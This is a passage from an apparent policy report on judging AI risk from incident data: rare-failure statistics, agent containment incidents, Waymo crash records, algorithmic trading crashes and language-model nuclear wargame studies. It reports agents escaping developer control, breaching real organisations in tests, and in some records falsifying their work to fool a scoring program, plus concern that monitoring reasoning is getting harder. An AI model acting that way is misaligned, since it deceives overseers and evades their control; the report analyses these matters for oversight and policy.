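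The incidents show that several leading developers ran agents they could not reliably contain or promptly stop. This is a strong reason to keep such agents off the internet until outsiders have tested the safeguards. It does not yet show that AI is unmanageable, because only OpenAI's October repairs look like a serious attempt to prevent the failure, and they have been in use for only a few months. The case that AI is unmanageable would be much stronger if agents broke out again despite those repairs and other developers with good safeguards had the same problem.

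Even a few months without incidents would be hard to interpret, because the models keep changing and safeguards that hold today's agents may not hold next year's. KTVU reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. Nobody can know in advance whether it will be the last, but the possibility is a reason to find out why this attack happened before a worse accident occurs.

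METR has called for independent investigators to find the causes of such behaviour, including training that may have encouraged it, and to judge whether the developer's fixes would work. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

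In November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Those reports matter because OpenAI's most successful fix relies on reading what its models write as they reason. METR found that the agents' reasoning in July was mostly open about what they were doing, and that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But in about 7% of the records it examined, agents had falsified some of what they had done, apparently as small experiments in fooling the scoring program. If reasoning becomes harder to read or records easier to falsify, developers will notice fewer incidents, so a fall in reports would not necessarily mean that agents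 were behaving better.

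## How much accident data is needed to judge?

A fall in reported AI incidents could just mean that people are using agents less. Dividing incidents by usage corrects for this, but only if somebody has recorded the usage. If an AI that reads hospital scans makes three dangerous errors in 600 scans, the hospital should probably switch it off, but three in 600,000 might be acceptable.

### The rule of three

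A system with no recorded accidents may still be dangerous. An AI that makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 scans has about a 75% chance of getting through 300 scans without one. A rule of thumb, the rule of three, gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record.

Let *p* be the chance of failure in one trial, and suppose that the trials are independent and *p* stays the same. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value they keep, called the 95% upper bound, therefore satisfies

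(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

After 300 clean scans the upper bound is 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 scans are too few to tell.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used the same reasoning to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no worse than that of human drivers. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion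 miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

Most of the miles needed to judge driverless cars therefore have to come from public use. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them were already on the road.

AI services often accumulate exposure much faster than cars do. If an agent does a million tasks a day and has no serious failure in four months, the upper bound on its serious failure rate is about 1 in 40 million tasks. That would be impressive, provided somebody would have noticed a failure. But the calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, as software reliability specialist Lorenzo Strigini pointed out (quoted in Jones 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Strictly speaking, the count has to start again when the developer replaces the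 model after four months.

### Why testing runs out for software

Some software must be more reliable than any practical test could confirm. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers would wait more than a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would also be too few to estimate the rate well.

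Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some time without failing. That observer should give even odds that it will run for the same time again without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another million is only about 1 in 1,000. An observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first watch the program run for a billion hours without failing.

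A developer might reply that its methods have always worked. If the observer again starts with no opinion, and *n* products out of *n* have been safe, the chance that the next one is safe is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After five safe models, the sixth therefore has a one-in-seven chance of being unsafe. Even this estimate is generous to the developer if the sixth model is much more capable than the others, because the formula treats them all as the same kind of product.

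Adding a second system to check the first doesn't solve the problem, even if the two share no code. Littlewood and Strigini noted that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. Butler and Finelli added that, at the reliability they were discussing, no feasible experiment could show that two programs fail independently.

Faster computers have since made much longer tests possible. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini found that the main doubts had become whether the simulated conditions were realistic and whether the test judged each answer correctly. They also denied having set one numerical limit for all software, as some readers had assumed. Both doubts about testing apply to AI agents, which can do millions of practice tasks but can sometimes tell practice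 from real use.

Testing is still useful when the acceptable error rate is higher. A clinic that could accept one dangerous error in 10,000 scans would need about 30,000 scans without one, which is a manageable trial. Testing can also check stricter targets for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that 1.3 years of testing at ten inputs a second could show that a program with one input a day meets their one-in-a-billion target. The testers would need realistic inputs, though, and a quick way to know the right answer to each.

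### Three breached organisations in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports three breached organisations in 141,006 test runs, or about 2 per 100,000 runs. AI developers rarely publish the number of runs along with their failures.

The range around that figure is wide because it is based on only three breaches. Three or more breaches would have had less than a 2.5% chance of occurring if the expected number had been below 0.62, as would three or fewer if it had been above 8.77. Dividing these limits by 141,006 gives a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 6 in 100,000, so the highest plausible rate is about fourteen times the lowest.

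Even that range is too narrow, because the runs were not independent. Six runs led to breaches, and four of them attacked the same company, which shared its name with the fictional target in the test. Repeating that test was likely to produce the same attack again. All three breaches also involved the same outside testing firm, in environments that both companies wrongly believed were cut off from the internet. If only 2,000 of the runs had an open connection, the breach rate among those would be 150 in 100,000, and we could learn very little from the other 139,006 about what agents do when they can reach the internet.

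The runs were also unlike public use. Anthropic told the models to break into a computer, told them they had no internet access, and left off the safeguards that protect its public products. It says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks, which may be true but is its own judgement. Public use has different dangers, such as agents that hold their users' real passwords. Applying the test rate to a billion ordinary tasks would predict about 21,000 breached organisations, but there is no good reason to believe that number or one a thousand times smaller.

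Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that, of the three models, the oldest carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. The company rightly cautioned that this was not a controlled comparison. The newest model's good behaviour comes from a single run, and even a model that misbehaves in 95% of runs has a 5% chance of behaving well in any one of them.

### How to tell whether repairs are working

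A regulator may be less interested in the average failure rate than in whether it is falling. Engineers often use a reliability-growth model, which describes how failures accumulate as people use a product and its maker repairs it. A common version is

*N*(*t*) = *λt*^*β*,

where *N*(*t*) is the expected total number of failures after an amount of use *t*. The constant *λ* (lambda) is the expected number after the first unit of use. The exponent *β* (beta) describes the trend. If *β* is 1, failures keep coming at a steady rate. If it is below 1, they are becoming rarer for the same amount of use, and if it is above 1, they are becoming more common.

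Here is an invented record for a coding agent whose customers multiply during its first year:

| Quarter | Tasks (millions) | Serious failures | Failures per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 12 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 48 | 40 | 0.8 |

The total rises from 10 failures after 1 million tasks to 80 after 64 million. Dividing the logarithm of the growth in failures by the logarithm of the growth in use gives

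*β* = ln(80 ÷ 10) ÷ ln(64 ÷ 1) = 2.08 ÷ 4.16 = 0.5.

The repairs seem to be working. Failures quadrupled in a year because the agent was used more widely, but a newspaper that had only the failure counts would mistake the increase for worse behaviour. Someone who put quarters into the formula instead of tasks would make the same mistake, getting ln 8 ÷ ln 4, or 1.5, and concluding that the agent was getting worse.

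These numbers fit the model perfectly because they are made up. With real data, an engineer would plot every point on logarithmic scales and fit a line whose slope estimates *β*. A precise estimate needs a fair number of failures. If the estimate is 0.5, the 95% range is roughly 0.4 to 0.6 with 80 failures, but roughly 0.1 to 1.1 with four, so the agent might not be improving at all. Serious AI failures are still rare enough that most developers would have closer to four than 80.

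Other changes can distort the trend. OpenAI was monitoring its agents' reasoning in September but not in July, so it would have recorded more breaches even if the agents had behaved the same. Customers may also give an agent harder work as they come to trust it, so it could fail more often even as it improves. A developer could make the trend look better by quietly narrowing its definition of a serious failure.

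Improvement also slows down. With *β* at 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times as much total use. The invented agent would have to complete about 25 trillion tasks to reach one failure per billion tasks, and it would have had about 50,000 serious failures by then. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) saw a similar slowdown in the testing of a military-style command and control system. They explained that faults causing frequent failures show up first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

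Butler and Finelli examined whether fixing bugs as they were found could make it practical to test software for very high reliability. They extrapolated from an experiment in which researchers had removed bugs from six programs one at a time. One program would have needed 23 repairs to reach the target reliability, and finding the last of those bugs would have taken 340,000 years. Even for the most promising program, finding the last bug would have taken about 45,000 years.

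Most such models also assume that repairs do no harm. Littlewood and Strigini objected that a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and that it could make a safety-critical program worse without limit. The risk is probably greater for AI, because retraining a model to stop one behaviour may change many others. A developer that retrains its model after an accident has arguably produced a new product with a short record, and a falling accident rate for the old product is only modest evidence about the new one.

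### Waymo's record

The best accident data for any AI system probably come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. A robotaxi's accidents and its main safety benefit can both be measured in injuries, by comparing the injuries it causes with those human drivers would have caused over the same distance. Judging a coding agent, by contrast, requires deciding how many hours of saved work are worth an injury.

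Waymo publishes its own figures. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute that US car insurers fund, gives an outside check:

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, up to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Comparison group | Human drivers in the same areas, weighted towards the streets where Waymo drives most | Human drivers in the same four cities, over 222 billion miles |
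| Injury crashes | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Other results | 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes that a driver would normally report to the police |

Waymo reports that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 183 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Both totals count every injury crash, whoever was at fault. Robotaxis also drive some extra miles, for example while empty between passengers, but at these rates they would have to drive more than five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced before injury crashes increased.

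Critics have reasonable objections to such comparisons. People report only some of their crashes, while Waymo has to report even minor ones, so researchers have to adjust the data. Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report, but that estimate is national and may not suit every city. IIHS researchers kept only the 22% of robotaxi crashes that they judged an ordinary driver would have reported. Their results also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the San Francisco figure might reflect inconsistency about which crashes are reportable.

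Streetsblog USA also called the human driver a "way too low" standard. Average drivers include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo says it would like a comparison with sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. A related complaint, that newer cars are safer whoever drives them, can be partly checked against insurance data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general, and 90% lower than for people driving recent models.

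Waymo's staff produced much of the evidence, including the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). IIHS found a similar result for injury crashes, which makes it unlikely that Waymo invented its advantage, but IIHS also had to rely on the mileage Waymo chose to publish. The main figures leave out motorways and come from cities without much snow. They also combine many software versions, so a recent update could have made the cars less safe without yet changing the total.

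Some harms don't appear in crash counts. Cummings, who later proposed the moratorium on generative AI in safety-critical systems, complained in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that stalled robotaxis could block ambulances and fire engines. She also reported that self-driving cars were in about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. Waymo's current figures look better, but it has improved least on human drivers in rear-end crashes. It had 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than human drivers, and these made up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes. In her 2023 article, Cummings wanted stricter oversight but thought it irresponsible to call for a ban or even a pause.

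Waymo's cars have now driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but Waymo still can't tell whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Driving that far without a death would show only that the cars' death rate is no higher than the national average. Waymo says it needs more miles before a comparison of deaths alone would be statistically meaningful. There is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people, and the injury categories include deaths, so a hidden excess of fatal crashes seems unlikely. Regulators would have a very weak case for banning these cars because of their accidents.

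### What incident databases can't measure

Most AI has no record of use comparable to Waymo's mileage. The AI Incident Database relies largely on press reports that people submit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically from news articles. Neither records how much people used the systems involved. The totals alone can't show whether a rise comes from worse AI, wider use or more news coverage of AI.

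Press reports also miss failures that nobody notices or wants to publicise. When Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had breached, the first two it reached had not detected anything. Without the company's own review, those breaches might never have entered any database.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tried to supply the missing exposure data for self-driving cars by dividing the database's incidents by the miles that companies reported driving autonomously in California. The raw number of incidents rose very slightly over time, while the rate per mile fell. This shows that adding exposure can reverse the direction of a trend, but neither trend was statistically significant, so the result does not show that the cars became safer.

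As the paper warns, its average of 1.67 incidents per million miles cannot be compared well with the similar national figure it gives for human drivers, about 2.1 police-reported crashes. The incidents came from several places, but the miles came only from California. The database also includes near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police.

Databases are still useful for learning how AI can fail. A single well-documented report can prove that a kind of accident is possible, and a developer can then test for it. Researchers can also compare the shares of different kinds of accident without knowing how much the AI was used. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for driverless cars from every company that reports crashes to the US government. The comparison can show that one type of crash makes up a larger share of robotaxi crashes than of crashes by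 human drivers, but not whether robotaxis have that type more often per mile.

US companies must report their robotaxi crashes but not their miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 50 crashes that a driver would normally have reported involving cars from Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, but could not calculate a crash rate without mileage data. A reporting rule for AI agents could avoid this problem by requiring developers to report the number of runs and the kind of work along with each failure.

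### A catastrophe with no precedent

Better reporting would do little to settle the chance of an accident that has never happened. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in about eighty years, but by the rule of three, this rules out only yearly chances above roughly 4%. People have used AI agents widely for perhaps three years. Over that period, the exact version of the rule puts the upper bound on the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 63%, which is higher than almost anyone's estimate. The break-even chance for an accident that kills 10 million people is 0.1% a year, and it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the risk was low enough.

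Counting smaller units, such as individual escapes, doesn't solve this problem. Suppose agents escape from their developers' control 1,000 times in a year and never cause a catastrophe. The rule puts the chance of catastrophe per escape below 0.3%. But if another 1,000 escapes are likely next year, that bound still allows for about three catastrophes. The problem is worse for human extinction, because anyone alive to check the record will find no extinction in it, however high the risk was.

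Near misses can improve estimates of how often agents escape and how quickly staff notice, but they provide little evidence about how likely an escaped agent is to cause a disaster that nobody can stop. People have to estimate that probability from theory, simulations and comparisons with other technologies, and their estimates may reasonably differ by a factor of a thousand.

Littlewood and Strigini's work helps explain why a few more quiet years would not end this disagreement. When the required reliability is far beyond what anyone can observe, an observer's conclusion depends almost entirely on what they believed beforehand. In their example, someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours can give it even odds of running for a million only if they believed nearly that much before the test. In 2011 they described the honest options for such a system. Its owners could use it with limited confidence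 or not at all. Society could also accept a lower standard, at least at first, but Littlewood and Strigini thought this should be an open political decision about acceptable risk, not a technical claim that the evidence could not support.

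## Can AI systems escalate faster than people can intervene?

Even a rare failure can be disastrous if nobody can stop it in time. People control a failing system only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to irreversible harm.

Suppose a pan of oil catches fire. The cook notices after 20 seconds, takes 10 seconds to remember not to use water, and needs 15 seconds to find a lid. With a total response time of 45 seconds, he can save the curtains if the fire takes two minutes to reach them, but not, however careful he is, if it takes 30 seconds.

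People have to be able to intervene in time even on a bad day, such as when a pan catches fire while the cook is in another room. The cook can respond faster, for example by keeping a lid beside the stove, or give himself more time by taking down the curtains. How quickly people need to respond depends on the harm. In September, OpenAI was alerted promptly and took about two and a half hours to stop its agent. That was soon enough for an agent that was only sending questions to a chatbot, but it would have been far too slow in a stock market.

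### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about 36 minutes. The CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and share trading, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. That approach works if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, were buying contracts and quickly reselling them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings. The volume rose,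 so the program sold faster, even though few traders wanted to keep the contracts.

By 2:45:28 the E-Mini had fallen 5.1%, and offers to buy had dropped to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

The pause didn't cover other markets, where many shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at least 60% away from 2:40 prices. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, which briefly erased $1 trillion, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Most prices were back to normal by 3:08, and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. This reversed much of the harm, but someone who had sold shares at half their normal price was stuck with the loss.

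The programs involved in the crash did what their owners had designed them to do, but the markets were so tightly coupled that the effects spread within minutes. Duffy (2010), who chaired the company that runs the E-Mini market, told the US Senate that the company had found no trades there that appeared to be errors.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a technician who had copied new software to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched this function on, so orders carrying that signal switched it on again on the eighth server. Because a change in 2005 had left the function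 unable to detect when an order was complete, it kept trading and made about 4 million trades to fill 212 customer orders.

Knight's staff had several chances to stop this. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning the error, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. When trading began, senior staff noticed unusual holdings and tried to find the fault while the system was still running. SEC investigators found that, in one attempt to fix it, staff removed the new software from the seven good servers, which made those servers start trading in the same way as the eighth.

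Knight therefore detected the problem fairly quickly but took too long to decide what to do. By the end, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. Its unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. The account where they accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the trading. If it had, trading might have stopped within seconds. The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

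### Why regulators chose circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops trading automatically when prices or orders cross a set limit. People choose the limit in advance, so nobody has to make a decision during the emergency. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash was one example. The US stock market also had a market-wide circuit breaker, but it did not trigger because it required a fall of at least 10% and the Dow had fallen about 9%.

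After the crash, regulators introduced five-minute trading pauses for individual shares whose price moved 10% within five minutes, and later replaced these with limits on how far a price could move. They also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market to a 7% fall. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, falls of that size halted trading four times, for 15 minutes each.

Some people wanted to ban high-frequency trading. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders had made the crash worse but had not caused it. They recommended short pauses and argued that other investors would end up paying any tax or fee on fast trading. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Automated trading was useful to many investors, including pension funds. A ban would have denied them these benefits every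 day to prevent a kind of accident that a five-second pause had helped to stop.

Circuit breakers can cause problems themselves. On 24 August 2015, US markets had more than 1,200 trading pauses, and the prices of some investment funds fell far below the value of the shares they held. Traders found it hard to price a fund when some of the shares it held weren't trading. Regulators also need companies to obey the rules. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of automated orders. Brokers had to comply from July 2011, but Knight broke the rule.

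A pause is fairly safe in a market because little happens when nobody trades for five seconds. A plane can't pause in mid-air, and in a war, a side that pauses alone may be attacked.

### Accidental and inadvertent escalation in war

Military strategists divide accidental escalation, in the broad sense used so far, into two kinds. They call it *accidental* when something happens that leaders did not order, such as a missile hitting the wrong ship. They call it *inadvertent* when leaders order an action without realising that the other side will see it as a serious escalation. For example, a government might send its submarines to sea to keep them safe, and its rival might see this as preparation for an attack.

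More reliable machines would help prevent accidental escalation in this narrow sense, but might do little about inadvertent escalation. A drone that follows its instructions perfectly can still do something that its owners did not know the enemy would consider an escalation.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, compared the Flash Crash to a possible "flash war" in his 2018 book *Army of None*. Each military has reason to make its systems faster than its rivals'. Militaries also keep their software secret, so nobody can test how opposing systems will interact. If one system fires in response to an ambiguous movement, the other may fire back before a commander understands what started the shooting. No outside authority can halt a war the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone.

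The comparison has limits because soldiers, ships and ammunition take time to move. A border clash can't grow into an invasion in 13 minutes. The danger is greatest with weapons that are already within range and have permission to fire, and with cyberattacks, which need no physical movement.

Nuclear missiles also leave little time to intervene. Early on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the US had launched one missile, and then four more. The missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to advise his superiors. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

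Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so it is uncertain whether he prevented a war. The incident is still good evidence that a person can notice when a warning system fails in a way its designers didn't anticipate. A programmer could have written Petrov's reasoning into the software as a rule to distrust warnings of small attacks, but only if they had thought of it beforehand.

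### What happens when AI models play out a nuclear crisis?

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the research organisation RAND, describes an early wargame about machine speed. Human players directed imagined forces, many of them autonomous, in a future confrontation in East Asia. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. To signal resolve, the players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines. This was one game with imaginary machines, so its result depended heavily on the participants' assumptions.

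In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make the decisions. In each simulation, one model played the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 turns, with options from trade agreements to nuclear attack. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models escalated early on and most occasionally jumped suddenly to violence or nuclear use, though peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

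*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games totaling 329 turns. The models played leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intended actions but could act differently. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the choice knew this was an accident.

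At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one, though Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of the accident rule. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other. The same kind of accident would have done much less harm early in the crisis, so a leader who plans to escalate to just short of disaster has little room for error.

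Two later studies asked models to make a single decision instead of playing a whole game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) told nine models to advise a country that wanted to win and could destroy its rival without risk of retaliation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios, about half of them on escalation. It asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

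| Study | Setting | How often models used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long games between two nuclear powers | 95% of games |
| Touchent | One move against a defenceless rival, with nothing in the prompt about morality | From 0% to 100%, depending on model, language and situation |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation to a real country | At most 1.9% of escalation answers for any model |

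Part of the difference comes from what the studies counted. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, so if every decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. The rest probably comes from the different settings. GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, but it launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs and recommended nuclear use in at most 1.9% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues.

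Small changes also had large effects on the models' decisions. When a strike was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched one in 40% of English runs but in no Japanese runs. Jensen and colleagues found that when models were asked the same escalation question five times, they gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or attacks most often when they were advising North Korea.

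### What can simulations show about real command systems?

None of the language-model studies tested whether people could intervene in time, because the simulations waited for each answer. The studies tested the models' judgement, which an operator has to rely on when there is no time to intervene.

The simulations don't show how often AI would start a nuclear war. Real leaders have advisers, allies and procedures, and no government is known to let a language model launch missiles. The models may have treated the crises as games, since Touchent told them they were games. When he asked directly about nuclear strikes, several refused to answer. Payne also had no human players for comparison. In a separate US–China wargame without nuclear options, Max Lamparth and colleagues found in 2024 that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. But the experts' choices in a wargame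 may not tell us much about how they would behave in a real crisis.

The studies are better evidence that testers can't certify a model as safe by watching it behave well in one kind of test. If a deadline or a change of language can reverse a model's advice, so could a real crisis, which will differ from every test. People also give inconsistent advice, but all copies of a model share the same weaknesses, and a government might consult hundreds of them.

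### The case for leaving machines in charge

Machines can also slow escalation. Better sensors could identify a false alarm sooner and give leaders more time to think. Losing an uncrewed vehicle may be easier to forgive than losing a crew. In June 2019, Iran shot down a US drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of a drone. But governments may take more risks with drones because no crew would be lost.

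The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in the 1980s, was partly automatic. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, it could let a small group of officers order a launch from a bunker. Some historians think it made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who knew their country could retaliate after their deaths would feel less pressure to act quickly. The argument is plausible, but an error in such a system could be catastrophic.

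Human judgement fails too. Less than four weeks before Petrov's false alarm, a Soviet pilot shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290. They believed it was descending to attack, but the ship's computers correctly recorded it climbing. An automatic system that relied on the altitude data might not have fired. But highly automated US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, killing three airmen.

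A country that gives up automation may also be at a disadvantage against its enemies. A fast missile flying just above the sea might come into view 30 kilometres from a ship and travel at 900 metres a second. The crew would have about 33 seconds to respond, which may be too little time for a person to check a computer's recommendation. Since about 1980, warships have had automatic guns to shoot down incoming missiles.

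This objection is weaker for nuclear weapons. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can retaliate hours or days after an attack, so it gains little from an automatic launch. A country with a small arsenal in known locations has more reason to want one, because a first strike could destroy all its missiles. Hiding its missiles or making them mobile would give its leaders more time without handing the decision to a machine.

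### What limits have states accepted?

In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The US, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made statements like these. The exceptions are Israel, which does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons, and North Korea.

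These commitments are political statements, with no inspections or penalties. They also allow AI to analyse warnings and suggest responses. If a president has six minutes to decide and spends five reading an AI's summary, there is little time to check it, even though a person still makes the decision.

States have accepted weaker limits on other weapons. Talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, began under a UN weapons convention in 2014 but have not produced a treaty. They require consensus, so one country can block an agreement. The UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further discussions, with Russia, North Korea and Belarus against. The US voted against a similar resolution a year later. US military policy, revised in 2023, required "appropriate levels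 of human judgment" over the use of force but did not ban autonomous weapons.

A ban would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but after they leave, an operator could update a weapon's software so that it no longer needs human approval to fire. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

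### Which uses could this evidence support banning?

The evidence supports different rules for different uses:

| Use | Can people intervene in time? | What a ban would cost | Restriction the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI launches nuclear weapons | Not after launch | Little for states that can retaliate later | Permanent ban |
| AI recommends whether to use nuclear weapons | Only if leaders have time to check its reasoning | Little, since human advisers already do this | Moratorium |
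| AI strikes back at another country without approval | Probably not before the other side responds | A slower response | Ban |
| AI shoots down incoming missiles | Often not | Undefended ships and cities | Permission within set limits |
| AI trades shares | Often not by hand, but circuit breakers can | Higher costs for investors | Automatic stops, no ban |

The case for banning AI from launching nuclear weapons doesn't depend much on the simulations. False alarms have happened, and nobody could recall a missile after a mistaken launch, even if models had behaved perfectly in every test. The case for a moratorium on nuclear advice from AI depends more on the experiments. The moratorium could end if models gave stable advice across languages, deadlines and repeated questions, and did better than human advisers in realistic exercises. Leaders would still need enough time to reject the advice.

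Machine speed alone is a poor reason for a ban. A market circuit breaker acts faster than people can, but its mistakes usually do little harm because it only pauses trading. Software that disconnects a government network during a suspected cyberattack could do some damage if the alarm is false, but people can reconnect the network. But software that automatically attacks the suspected culprit could hit the wrong country and start a conflict that switching off the software would not stop.

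Missile defence falls between these cases. An automatic gun can kill people if it mistakes an airliner for a missile. Its operators can reduce that danger by switching on automatic fire only during an attack and limiting it to objects that move like missiles. They also need to be able to stop the gun at once. If a system kept shooting down friendly or civilian aircraft despite these limits, the case for withdrawing it would be much stronger, even if ships might then have to stay out of range of enemy missiles.

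## Who can order an AI system withdrawn today, and on what evidence?

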